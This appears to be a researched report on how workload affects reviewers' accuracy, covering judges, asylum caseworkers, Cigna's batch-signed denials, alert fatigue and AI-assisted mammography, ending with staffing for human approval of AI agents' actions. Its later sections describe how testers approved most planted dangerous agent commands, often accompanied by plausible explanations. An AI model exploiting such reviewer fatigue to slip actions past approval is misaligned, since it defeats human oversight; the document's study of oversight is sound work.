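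Honest judges can show the same pattern, because allowing a claim takes less work than refusing one. A judge can approve a strong claim from the documents alone, but generally has to offer a hearing before refusing one. A refusal also needs fuller written reasons, since the claimant may appeal. Suppose an allowance takes two hours and a refusal takes five. A judge who allows half of all claims will decide about 500 a year, while one who allows 95% will decide more than 800 in the same hours. The second judge's higher output results from leniency, but a manager who saw only the totals might think the heavy caseload had caused the high allowance rate.

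Allowance rates can also change substantially for reasons other than quotas. The national rate at hearings fell by 22 percentage points between 2007 and 2015, while the agency's expectation of 500 to 700 dispositions stayed in place. Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2024) attribute 28–36% of the fall, or about 6 to 8 points, to new training and the replacement of judges who had trained under older methods. The quota may still have made judges more generous, but its effect was clearly too small to keep allowance rates high.

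The judges' union said in its lawsuit that the quota led some judges to grant more claims and left others unable to reason carefully. Granting more claims would be a change in decision threshold, while careless reasoning would probably make judges worse at telling valid claims from invalid ones. Judge Richard Posner, writing for the appeals court that rejected the suit in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Colvin* (2015), accepted that lighter workloads might lead judges to refuse more claims. But he pointed out that hiring more judges could have the same effect, and that nobody would call that interference with their independence. The court was deciding whether the union had a legal case, so its ruling isn't evidence of whether the quota affected decisions.

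### When a colleague retires

To isolate the effect of workload, researchers need something that gives judges more work without changing their attitudes or the kinds of cases they hear. In *Workplace disruptions, judge caseloads, and judge decisions*, Shumway and Wilson (2022) used the retirements of Social Security judges to study how their colleagues decide when they are busier. When a judge retired, the remaining judges in the study disposed of about 5% more cases for six months.

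This is a better source of variation than differences between busy and less busy judges, since a colleague turning 65 doesn't in itself make a judge more lenient. But the change in load is small. A 5% increase gives a judge who normally decides 45 cases a month about two more. If she doesn't work longer hours, her time per case falls by about ten minutes, from three and a quarter hours.

In the patent study, examiners granted 10 to 19 percentage points more applications when their time per application fell by about half. If Social Security judges responded as strongly, a ten-minute (5%) cut in time might raise their allowance rate by only about one point. The agency's records cover enough decisions to detect such a small rise, but other small changes could easily cause it.

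The most obvious candidate explanation is that the extra cases differ from the usual ones. A retiring judge might finish the simple cases and leave the difficult ones for colleagues. If the extra 5% of cases had an allowance rate 20 points above or below the usual one, the remaining judges' overall rate would move by about one point even if they treated every claim exactly as before. Comparing only the cases already on the remaining judges' lists when their colleague retired would avoid this problem.

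### A flood of immigration appeals

Huang found a much larger sudden increase in caseloads in the American appeals courts. In 2002 the government sped up its internal reviews of deportation orders, and many more immigrants took their cases to the federal courts. Two of the regional appeals courts, known as circuits, received most of these cases, and their caseloads rose by more than 40%. Caseloads in the other circuits changed comparatively little.

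Huang (2011) found in *Lightened Scrutiny* that circuits flooded with immigration appeals became less likely to overturn lower court decisions in unrelated civil appeals, such as contract disputes. Studying unrelated cases helped rule out a change in the strength of the appeals as the explanation. Any change in the results of immigration appeals could have come from weaker appeals joining the queue, but a surge in deportation cases shouldn't make contract disputes any weaker.

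The comparison with the other circuits removes national trends. Suppose the reversal rate fell from 15% to 12% in the flooded circuits and from 15% to 14% elsewhere. The one-point fall elsewhere would reflect the national trend, and the surge would account for the remaining two points in the flooded circuits.

The main weakness is that only two circuits had a surge in appeals. Although they handled thousands of appeals, any other change in those two courts at the same time, such as new judges or new rules for handling appeals, could also have affected reversals. If lawyers expected long delays, they might also have settled some of their stronger appeals, leaving the courts with a weaker set.

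Even if the surge caused the fall, we can't tell whether the judges made more mistakes. Upholding the lower court is usually less work than explaining why it was wrong, so overloaded judges may have let errors stand. They may also have stopped overturning reasonable decisions that they would not have made themselves. To find out, judges with plenty of time would have to review a sample of the upheld decisions.

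Overload seems to have made appeals judges less willing to intervene, whereas a shortage of time made patent examiners grant more patents. In both jobs, reviewers moved towards the decision that needs less justification. A manager would need to know which decision that is before applying this as a general rule. A benefits judge can usually write a shorter decision when she allows a claim, but an agency could reverse the incentive by asking for detailed reasons for allowances.

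### Would another judge decide the same way?

Disagreement between judges can also be a sign of poor decisions, but it is hard to measure from grant rates. Two judges who each grant half of all claims might agree on every case or on none. If one grants 30% and the other 50%, they could disagree on 20% to 80% of the same cases. As Fischman explains, when only one judge decides each case, researchers can estimate a range for the rate of disagreement but not its exact level.

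TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* reports that the gap between judges' asylum denial rates within an American immigration court grew by 27% on average while backlogs increased. The typical applicant faced a gap of more than 56 percentage points between the harshest and most lenient judge. TRAC acknowledges that it can't definitively link the wider gap to pressure for faster decisions.

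The gap between the highest and lowest denial rates on a court also tends to widen when the court hires more judges. If judges' denial rates follow a normal curve, the expected gap is about 32% larger among ten judges than among five. Doubling the number of judges could therefore produce most or all of the reported growth in the gap, even if no judge's denial rate changed.

Auerbach and Sobel (2026), in *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents*, reanalysed asylum applications filed in the United States between 2007 and 2014. They compared each judge only with colleagues who could have received the same cases, and adjusted for recorded differences between cases. They found limited disparity between judges and conclude that earlier researchers exaggerated the problem. Their method can't measure agreement directly, and it assumes the records contain everything that affects both the assignment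 of a case and its outcome.

### Two judges on the same refugee claim

Researchers can estimate disagreement between judges in Canada's Federal Court because two judges may decide the same case in turn. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, studied how the court handled people whom the country's refugee board had refused between 1995 and 2012.

One judge reads the papers and decides whether the claimant has an "arguable case". About 14% of claimants pass this stage and get a full hearing, usually before a different judge, and 44% of those win. The court assigns judges almost at random at both stages.

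Suppose that judges A and B each let 14% of claimants through. If half of the claimants A lets through win their hearings but only 38% of B's do, A is better at picking out strong cases. Claimants are assigned to judges at random and both judges let the same share through, so neither the mix of cases nor leniency explains the difference. In the real data, the success rate of claimants who were let through ranged from 37% for a first judge at the 10th percentile to 56% for one at the 90th.

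Norris turned this idea into a statistical model. A judge approves a claim of strength r if:

r > γ + ε

Here γ (gamma) is the judge's threshold, and ε (epsilon) is a random error in how she reads the case, normally distributed with standard deviation σ (sigma). A strict judge has a high γ and an inconsistent one has a large σ, so the model separates a judge's leaning from her accuracy, much as signal detection theory does.

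Norris estimates that two first-stage judges with the same approval rate would disagree on 13.2% of cases. Judges approve so few claimants that even two who each chose 14% at random would disagree on only 24% of cases. On average, an equally strict colleague would have rejected 58% of the claimants whom a judge approved.

The 13.2% figure assumes that different judges make unrelated errors. Without that assumption, Norris can say only that judges disagree on at least 3.6% of cases. If a badly written file misleads every judge in the same way, they will agree more often than the model predicts. The hearing is also an imperfect test of the first decision, because the second judge can be wrong too and may learn something from the lawyers that wasn't in the papers.

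Norris counted the first-stage refugee cases that the court assigned to each judge each month. He compared each judge's busy months with the same judge's quiet ones, so differences in ability between judges shouldn't affect the result. A 10% heavier load made judges about 2% less consistent. At that rate, doubling the load would increase the spread of a judge's errors by about 15%.

Experience mattered much more. The spread of errors fell by about 60% after a judge's first year. Norris estimates that if every judge were in their first year, two equally strict judges would disagree on 74% of the claimants approved by at least one of them. If every judge had more than ten years' experience, they would disagree on 30%.

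The workload effect seemed to come entirely from judges with less than five years' experience. This might mean that experienced reviewers can cope with more cases, but the evidence for a difference between the two groups is weak (p = 0.11). Norris also counted only refugee cases, which make up about 70% of the judges' work. If judges had fewer other cases in months with many refugee cases, he will have underestimated the effect of workload.

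Some of the model's assumptions are debatable. To help separate thresholds from errors, Norris assumed that deciding late in the week or holding a hearing at noon changes a judge's strictness but not her accuracy. He based this partly on the Israeli parole study. His main results were similar when he left out the timing of decisions. He also surveyed refugee lawyers, who tended to rate the judges his model found consistent as consistent too, although the relationship was weak.

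This is still some of the best evidence that a heavier caseload makes decisions less accurate as well as more lenient or strict. The effect is modest and applies to judges reading written files rather than holding hearings.

### Asylum decisions in Britain's backlog drive

Officials at the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, interview asylum applicants and decide their claims. In late 2022 the Prime Minister promised that by the end of 2023 the government would clear the "legacy" backlog of claims made before 28 June 2022. The Home Office processed 96% of these claims in time, according to the Migration Observatory's *The UK's Asylum Backlog* (2023).

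Part of the fall came from claims that ended without a decision on whether the applicant was a refugee. Applicants or the government withdrew around 24,000 claims in 2023, more than four times as many as the year before, and many of the applicants later re-entered the system. *An inspection of asylum casework*, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's report based on visits during the drive, found that withdrawals made up 22% of all decisions since June 2022 and that only one withdrawal had gone through a formal quality check. Officials had also sacrificed routine checks on interviews and other decisions to increase output.

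The Home Office scores a sample of decisions from 1 to 5. Scores of 1 and 2 are satisfactory and allow only minor errors. A 3 means at least one significant error, and a 4 means a more serious "fail" error in a decision that was probably still correct. A 5 usually means that the decision was probably wrong, though serious errors over matters such as safeguarding also count. The inspectorate's later report, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), gives these figures for the main teams deciding adult claims:

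| Period | Decisions sampled | Satisfactory (1–2) | Serious errors, outcome probably correct (3–4) | Probably wrong, or special policy failure (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 – March 2024 | 998 | 45% | 48% | 7% |
| April 2024 – March 2025 | 3,069 | 51% | 42% | 7% |
| November 2024 – October 2025 | 3,040 | 54% | 40% | 6% |

Between July 2019 and December 2020, the Home Office met the 75% target in some quarters and narrowly missed it in others. Quality therefore seems to have been much lower during the drive than three years earlier, and to have recovered only slightly since.

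These scores are less precise than they look. The Home Office changed its scoring method in October 2022, which weakens the comparison with 2020. Its own analysis found that 62% of decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025, and the inspectors could not reconcile that figure with their 54%. The definition of a good decision affects the results even more. The department planned to describe decisions that score 3 or 4 as "correct decisions with errors", which would make 94% of the same sample correct.

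The share of decisions scoring 5 hardly changed across the three periods. If the checkers were right, caseworkers improved their reasoning and record-keeping after the drive but reached the wrong outcome about as often.

### Haste, new staff and new rules

The best evidence that haste did harm comes from asylum interviews. These had no time limit until the end of 2020, and only 2.1% of cases needed a further interview. In 2023 the Home Office introduced a two-hour limit, and it later added an optional extension. Between October 2024 and June 2025, almost 18% of completed interviews required another one. Inspectors found files in which caseworkers had asked applicants to keep their answers short or had failed to explore important facts. An internal review in autumn 2024 found the same problems, and staff blamed time pressure.

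The Home Office disputes parts of this account. It says that a more flexible system introduced in November 2024 allows at least two and a half hours, and that interviews recently averaged two hours and one minute. Repeat interviews could also reflect a lack of skill. Inspectors found that poor practice in the original interview caused up to 75% of one type of repeat interview in February 2025. A caseworker might leave out an important question because she is short of time or because nobody taught her to ask it.

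Many caseworkers were new. The Home Office recruited more than 800 between January and September 2023 without testing whether they could analyse evidence, make decisions or write well. In a 2025 survey by the inspectorate, 44% of the 252 caseworkers who answered said they had received no mentoring. Staff left at an annual rate of 42% in the year or so to May 2025, typically after about 11 months.

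New staff could explain most of the fall in quality, even if caseworkers were no more rushed than before. Suppose 75% of experienced caseworkers' decisions are still satisfactory, compared with 40% of new caseworkers' decisions. If new staff make 60% of all decisions, the overall score will be 54%, which is what the inspectors found. Norris's judges improved most after their first year, and many Home Office caseworkers don't stay that long.

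Inexperience and haste probably also made each other's effects worse. An experienced caseworker may be able to cover the important facts in two hours when a new one can't. To separate the two effects, the Home Office could take caseworkers who had been in the job since 2020 and compare their scores from before and after the interview limit, using the same scoring method throughout.

The cases and rules changed as well. During the drive, staff from other departments used a streamlined process to grant asylum to more than 13,000 adults with straightforward claims. These cases should have made good scores easier to achieve, unless officials left them out of the sample. Legislation in 2023 then made it much harder for some applicants to get legal status.

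Grant rates are an unreliable measure of haste. The overall rate fell to 38% in the year to June 2026, and EIN's *Asylum claims decline by 21% in year ending June 2026* reports that the rate for Syrians fell from 98% to 10%. The fall of the Syrian government in December 2024 explains that drop far better than any change in how caseworkers made decisions.

In July 2025 the Home Office raised its output targets, although none of its main asylum teams was meeting its quality target. The quality scores can't show whether the higher targets did harm. They rose slightly, from 51% in the year to March 2025 to 54% in the year to October 2025, but only about four months of the later period came after the increase, and a quality improvement plan had begun in March. In the inspectors' survey that summer, 86% of caseworkers disagreed that their targets were at the right level, though unhappy staff may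 have been more likely to reply.

### What appeals add

People outside the Home Office are much less satisfied with its decisions than its own checkers are. ECRE's *AIDA country report on the United Kingdom* says that judges decided 14,117 asylum appeals in 2025 and allowed 39.5% of them. The share of appeals that ended in a withdrawal rose from 17% in the first quarter to 42% in the last. In most of these cases, the Home Office withdrew its refusal, either to grant asylum or to decide the claim again.

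*A quick one from me on the stats*, a commentary on the official figures, calls the Home Office's estimate that only 6% of its decisions are probably wrong "unrealistically generous" in view of these appeal results. That is a fair suspicion, but the estimate covers grants as well as refusals, while judges see only the refusals that applicants contest. Judges can also consider evidence that the caseworker never had.

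Wrongful grants are harder to detect because nobody appeals against them. In August and September 2025, a Home Office team re-examined 47 grants and found that 37 (79%) didn't contain enough evidence to support a decision. The inspectors overstate this finding when they describe these grants as likely to be incorrect, because someone can be a genuine refugee even if the caseworker failed to record why. Still, the 79% figure is hard to reconcile with an error rate of 6%.

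Faster decisions also moved part of the queue to the courts. The number of people waiting for an initial decision fell from just under 125,000 to around 64,000 over 2025, according to the Migration Observatory's *Asylum hotel numbers remain high as asylum processing cuts one backlog* (2026), while the backlog of appeals grew. More refusals would lead to more appeals even if every decision were sound, so this growth doesn't prove that quality fell. A department that measures only its initial backlog will still overestimate how much time it has saved.

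### Does checking repair the damage?

Ho and colleagues found that a randomised quality check at the Board of Veterans' Appeals had no appreciable effect on appeals or reversals. When staff attorneys found a legal error in a draft decision, they sent the judge a memorandum so that she could correct it before the decision went out. The check is the best test of the idea that, if hurried reviewers make more mistakes, an agency could let them work quickly and have someone else correct the errors.

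The memoranda made so little difference partly because the attorneys objected to few drafts, about 8% in fiscal year 2022. If the rate was similar in the years Ho's team studied, even perfect corrections could have changed only a small share of the decisions. The court sends back most of the cases that veterans appeal, so the attorneys evidently did not object to many of the problems that it later acted on.

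Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme's design probably caused this. The Board used the same checks to correct drafts and to report its accuracy. Every error an attorney recorded lowered the published accuracy rate, so a strict standard would have helped veterans but made the Board look worse.

The study therefore shows only that a lenient check does little good. A check that applied the court's own standard might have prevented many reversals. The Board could have used one set of reviews to measure accuracy and another to correct drafts, so that attorneys correcting drafts had no reason to overlook errors.

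The Home Office has a different problem, which is that it checks too few decisions. It aims to sample 2% of asylum decisions and returns those with serious errors to the caseworker. Managers can use a sample of that size to estimate how bad the problem is, but if 46% of decisions are unsatisfactory, the checks correct fewer than one in every hundred decisions and leave about 45 unsatisfactory ones uncorrected.

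Senior Home Office staff review the work of the specialists who assess caseworkers, and they rated only 38% of the specialists' assessments of decisions as satisfactory in the year to October 2025. Some teams weren't carrying out these reviews at all.

Checking every decision would avoid the coverage problem, but it would take time from the people best able to decide difficult cases. If a check takes half as long as a decision and the agency hires nobody new, checking everything would cut its output by a third. An agency with a growing backlog will find that hard to accept, and may instead reduce its checks when its reviewers are under the most pressure, as the Home Office did in 2023.

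## Reviewing cases that a machine has prepared

An agency that can't afford more checking can have software do part of the work, such as sorting claims, marking suspicious areas on a scan or proposing an action for a person to approve. This may save the reviewer time, but hurried reviewers seem to drift towards the decision that takes the least work. When software has already proposed an answer, that usually means accepting it.

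A reviewer who accepts every answer from the software without checking it can also score better than a careful one, if all mistakes count equally. Suppose the software gets 980 of 1,000 cases right. The reviewer who accepts everything makes 20 mistakes. A careful colleague who catches 80% of the software's errors but wrongly rejects 3% of its correct answers lets through 4 errors and adds 29 of her own, for a total of 33.

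Software can also produce cases much faster than people can. A radiographer needs several minutes to take a set of images, which limits how quickly the radiologist receives them, while a software agent can propose its next command within seconds. The reviewer may see only the software's conclusion, in which case extra time won't help her find a flaw in the file behind it.

### Insurance denials signed in batches

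All of these problems appeared together at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". For certain tests and treatments, the software checks the diagnosis on each bill against a list of those for which Cigna will pay. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna, to be denied. Former employees said these doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

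Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. At three minutes each, they would have taken her more than three years of full-time work.

The doctors in Monteiro's experiment recognised most abnormal X-rays within a second, but they already had the X-rays in front of them. 1.2 seconds is too short to open a patient's file and decide whether a test was necessary.

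The doctors weren't necessarily overworked, however. Cigna seems to have wanted a process that needed almost none of their time. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list, and estimated this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Former executives said an ordinary denial, which involves a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Individual review might therefore have cost more than it saved.

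Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple way to pay doctors faster. It said the process covers about 50 low-cost procedures, applies only after treatment, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it handles. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a different diagnosis code or appeal. Cigna also said that its medical directors review claims when the codes don't match, but it is hard to see how they could do much more than sign in 1.2 seconds per claim.

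### Why nobody knows the error rate

We can't tell from the 1.2-second figure how many denials were wrong, because that depends on how good Cigna's list was and whether doctors entered the right codes. If the list was good and the codes were right, most of the denials could have been correct under Cigna's policies even though nobody read the files.

Appeals can't settle this, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Even if four in five of those appeals succeeded, they would expose errors in only 4% of all denials and provide no information about the 95% that patients didn't contest.

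A congressional committee chair cited a higher figure in a letter reported in a ProPublica follow-up article. Patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, private plans for older and disabled people, appealed about a fifth of denied treatment requests and won about 80% of those appeals. But those denials came before treatment and didn't go through PxDx, and patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

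One patient's experience suggests that giving doctors more time wouldn't have prevented every mistaken denial. Cigna refused to pay for Nick van Terheyden's $350 vitamin D test, although the test had found a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor considered his records and upheld the denial because they showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer disagreed and overturned the denial.

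Independent doctors could estimate the error rate by reviewing a random sample of the denials using the full files. They should also review claims that the software paid automatically, to find out whether it paid any that should have been denied.

### Lawsuits and new laws

Several patients sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, and the court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed part of the case to continue. Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that PxDx met this requirement because doctors signed the denials. Judge Dale Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

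At that stage, the judge had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so his ruling isn't a finding about what Cigna's doctors did. He removed three of the six patients from the PxDx claims because Cigna had provided undisputed evidence that the system hadn't processed their bills. In its later answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

The case was still unresolved in August 2026, when the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Two named patients remained, and the court had not yet decided whether they could represent a wider class. The schedule put the trial in November 2027. Another class action over PxDx was under way in Connecticut.

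The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) counts four states that passed laws in 2025 restricting insurers' use of AI to deny care as medically unnecessary. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven more laws that limit AI in decisions about coverage or payment. Most of them require a person to take part in a denial or forbid insurers from relying on AI alone.

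Laws that apply only to AI may not cover a system like PxDx, which Cigna describes as simple code-matching. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) avoids this problem by not mentioning AI. Since July 2026, it has required a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually and use independent judgment, without relying solely on recommendations from any other source. But it sets no minimum time, so regulators would have to decide whether ten seconds is enough. Colorado's law, which takes effect in 2027, also requires periodic audits of the software's accuracy, which could reveal wrongful denials that a signature requirement would miss.

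### Repeated alerts and total workload

Doctors also receive proposals from software while they treat patients, such as a warning that two drugs interact or a reminder that a vaccine is due. Many doctors ignore most of these messages, a habit often blamed on "alert fatigue".

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested whether this fatigue comes from the total amount of work or from the alerts themselves. They analysed about 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug warnings sent to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. A typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

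| Change | Effect on the acceptance rate for reminders |
|---|---|
| 100 more patient visits a year | 1% higher (95% confidence interval 0% to 2% higher) |
| One more reminder per visit | 30% lower (18% to 40% lower) |
| Repeats make up five percentage points more of all reminders | 10% lower (5% to 14% lower) |

Clinicians who received more reminders per visit, or more repeats for the same patient, accepted a smaller share of them, but those with more visits were no less likely to accept reminders. Acceptance of six new reminders showed no general decline over time. Only acceptance of a flu vaccine reminder peaked early and then fell, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere.

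This is weak evidence that heavy workloads are harmless. Visits per year measure annual volume, not how busy each day was, and the study had no data on time pressure.

The results for repeats are also hard to interpret, because accepting an alert isn't always the right decision. Suppose a doctor receives 100 reminders and accepts only the 20 that are useful. If the software then adds 100 useless repeats, her acceptance rate will fall from 20% to 10%, although her judgement is as good as before. The same arithmetic could explain another result that Ancker and colleagues cite. When a hospital removed irrelevant alerts, the share its pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%. If half the alerts disappeared and the pharmacists accepted the same ones as before, the rate would drop by exactly that much.

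Ignoring reminders could be a cause of repeated reminders as well as a result of them, because a clinician who ignores a reminder will presumably see it again at the patient's next visit.

A smaller study that Ancker's team cites comes closer to measuring mistakes. Experts read patients' records and judged which drug warnings doctors had been wrong to override. The only factor linked to these mistakes was the number of less important alerts that appeared at the same time. This supports the idea that unnecessary alerts make people miss necessary ones.

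Self-reported fatigue is a poor substitute for such a check, because someone who ignores every alert may feel fine. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff blamed time pressure and irrelevant alerts for their fatigue, but one said that useless alerts caused no fatigue because staff didn't rely on them.

### Mammograms sorted by software

Software can also reduce the number of cases people review. The best test is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers.

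According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader. That is an average of about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, which is consistent with the 44% fall in reading workload given in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference could be due to chance, but the results rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers with AI, the limit the researchers had set.

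MASAI shows that a screening programme can remove almost half its readings without losing accuracy, if its software is good enough. It doesn't test whether radiologists make fewer mistakes when they have less work, because it randomised women rather than workloads. A radiologist could have read the same number of mammograms a day in both groups. AI also helped to find the cancers, so we can't attribute the higher sensitivity to a lighter workload.

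*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports how long radiologists in Germany spent reading mammograms with the help of AI software. The software tagged some mammograms as normal and raised an alert if a radiologist cleared a mammogram that it had classified as highly suspicious. The median reading time was 16 seconds for mammograms tagged normal, 30 seconds for those with no tag and 99 seconds for those in the alert category.

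| Mammograms read with AI | Tagged normal | Not tagged normal |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 105,848 |
| Average reading time | 39 seconds | 67 seconds |
| Cancers found | 20 | 1,659 |
| Hours of one reader's time per cancer found | 84 | 1.2 |

Reading the scans the software had marked normal took a great deal of time and found very few cancers. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that if nobody had read those scans, screening with AI would still have found about 17% more cancers than ordinary screening. The study's figures leave out cancers that appeared later, so they don't measure how many both the software and the radiologists missed.

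The tags may also have made radiologists less careful. In the comparison group, radiologists couldn't see the tags and found 25 cancers among the 107,164 mammograms that the software had classed as normal. At that rate, the radiologists using AI should have found about 36 cancers among the mammograms tagged normal, but they found 20. Chance would produce a gap this large roughly one time in twenty. Radiologists also chose when to use the AI, and may have used it for easier mammograms. Those using it recalled slightly more of the women whose mammograms were classed as normal than the comparison group did (12 per 1,000 compared with 11), which doesn't suggest that they were dismissing these cases without checking them properly.

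Even if the tags caused the whole gap, they led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers, while radiologists found 204 after accepting the software's alerts. Radiologists still have to look carefully at the mammograms that matter, and they seem to have done so here.

### Code review and permission prompts

There is much less evidence on agent approvals. The study of AI-written code by Yu and colleagues counted approvals and comments, not missed defects. A better test would trace later bugs to the approved changes and compare each reviewer's busy weeks with her quiet ones, much as Norris did with Canadian judges.

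Anthropic's test with planted commands does count misses, but it doesn't isolate the effect of workload. So neither study shows how many more errors reviewers make when they have more to approve.

If Anthropic's figures are right, load is also the smaller part of the problem. Out of 100 dangerous commands, testers would allow 83 early in a session and 95 after fifty or more prompts. Keeping every session short would therefore stop about 12 more, but testers would still allow 83. Their employer would gain more by finding out why reviewers miss so many even when they are fresh. The prompts may be unclear, or the reviewers may have little at stake or be used to clicking "approve".

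### Which older evidence fits best

Agent approvals differ from the older kinds of review in several ways that affect how far the evidence applies:

| Setting | How common bad cases are | What reviewers learn afterwards | Time per case | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | About 6 cancers per 1,000 women | Results of follow-up tests; missed cancers may take years to appear | Often under a minute | Specialist doctors |
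| Social Security hearings | Common: judges approve about 58% of claims | Results of appeals, mainly against refusals | Nearly five hours | Judges |
| PxDx denials | Share of wrongful denials unknown | Little: Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal | 1.2 seconds | Doctors who don't open the file |
| Agent permission prompts | Unknown, but probably rare | Sometimes visible damage; little about blocked actions | Probably seconds | Anyone from a professional programmer to a beginner |

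Breast screening is the best guide to how decisions on quick permission prompts change over a session. Both involve fast decisions about a long stream of mostly harmless cases. Mammogram readers became less willing to flag anything as a session went on, and the prevalence effect suggests that people approving prompts would do the same even when rested. Ancker's study gives another reason to remove repeated prompts, although it can't show that doing so prevents mistakes.

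Breast screening is a poor guide to how many dangerous actions people will catch. Norwegian radiologists still found more than 80% of cancers after 200 cases, while Anthropic's testers always caught a much smaller share of dangerous actions. Radiologists have years of training and can see the whole image. A person approving a command may not see the code it will run, and the request often comes with a plausible explanation of why it is needed, whereas a mammogram comes with no argument that it is normal.

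Reviewing a large piece of AI-written code is more like examining a patent. The reviewer has to search for flaws that may be well hidden, the work can take hours, and approval needs less explanation than rejection. Patent examiners granted weaker patents when they had less time, and that finding is therefore the best available warning against tight quotas for code review. It doesn't show how much time is enough, because code reviewers can run tests and ask for changes in ways that patent examiners can't.

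Benefits and parole decisions are less useful comparisons for either task because bad cases are common and reviewers often have to weigh conflicting evidence rather than spot a rare danger. The Cigna case is closest in design to agent approval, since software proposes the decision and a person signs it. But without an error rate, it can't show how much accuracy a reviewer loses when working faster.

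## Planning reviewer capacity for agent approvals

An organisation that wants people to approve its agents' actions has to decide how many reviewers to hire before anyone has measured how workload affects their accuracy. It can estimate fairly well how many it needs to get through the work. Predicting how many dangerous actions they will miss is much harder, and accounting for those misses could easily double the number of reviewers worth hiring.

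### From approvals to people

The basic calculation divides the work by the time available for it:

reviewers needed = (cases per day × minutes per case) / (productive minutes per reviewer × utilisation)

Productive minutes are those left in a shift after lunch, breaks, meetings and training. *Utilisation* is the share of those minutes spent reviewing. Suppose agents send 2,400 approval requests a day and each takes two minutes to review, for a total of 4,800 minutes. If each reviewer has 300 productive minutes a day and the manager plans for 80% utilisation, each can spend 240 minutes reviewing. The organisation therefore needs 20 reviewers, who will each decide 120 requests a day.

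All 20 reviewers have to be at work whenever the agents run, so if each works 220 days a year and the agents run on 260, the organisation must employ about 24. The formula also assumes the work is spread over the day. If a quarter of the requests arrived in a single hour, they would occupy all 20 reviewers for the whole hour, and nobody could take a break.

Minutes per case is the hardest input to get right. The US Federal Aviation Administration has a similar problem in staffing air traffic control, and uses a model to estimate how long controllers' tasks take. The Transportation Research Board's *Air Traffic Controller Staffing in the En Route Domain* judged this model better than earlier ones because it accounts for traffic complexity, but recommended collecting more data on how controllers actually perform their tasks. For agents, a manager should at least time simple and complex requests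 separately. She should also time reviewers who are working carefully, because if she uses the average from a team that is already rushing, the formula will provide only enough staff to work at that pace.

Many people who approve agents' actions have another job to do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while supervising the agent. At 80% utilisation, a programmer who can spare 30 minutes a day for approvals has time for only 12 two-minute requests.

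### Why reviewers need slack

At 95% utilisation, 17 reviewers could do the work of 20. But requests arrive irregularly, and a reviewer can't use a quiet ten minutes to decide requests that haven't arrived yet. In the simplest model of a queue with one reviewer, the average wait before she starts on a request is:

mean wait = service time × ρ / (1 − ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is utilisation and the service time is the average time a reviewer spends on a case. The last column below gives the wait when 20 reviewers share a single queue.

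| Utilisation | Mean wait, one reviewer | Mean wait, 20 reviewers sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 minutes | 8 seconds |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 33 seconds |
| 95% | 38 minutes | 1.5 minutes |

Agents wait less when reviewers share a queue, because a request is held up only when all 20 reviewers are busy. At 80% utilisation, agents would wait 320 hours a day in total if each reviewer had a separate queue, compared with about five hours if all 20 shared one. But pooling works only if any reviewer can judge any request. A coding agent usually asks the person who gave it the task, because that person knows what it is supposed to do.

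The simple formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times vary in a particular way. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general version for people reviewing AI output. It multiplies the simple formula's wait by (1 + c²)/2, where c² is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. If every request took exactly two minutes, c² would be zero and the wait at 80% utilisation would fall from eight minutes to four. If nine requests in ten took one minute and the tenth took 11, the average would still be two minutes, but the wait would rise to 13.

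Even a pooled team needs slack in case demand exceeds the forecast. Twenty reviewers working every productive minute can decide 3,000 two-minute requests a day. If they normally get 2,400, a 10% increase still fits within that capacity. If they normally get 2,850, the same increase adds 135 undecided requests to the backlog each day.

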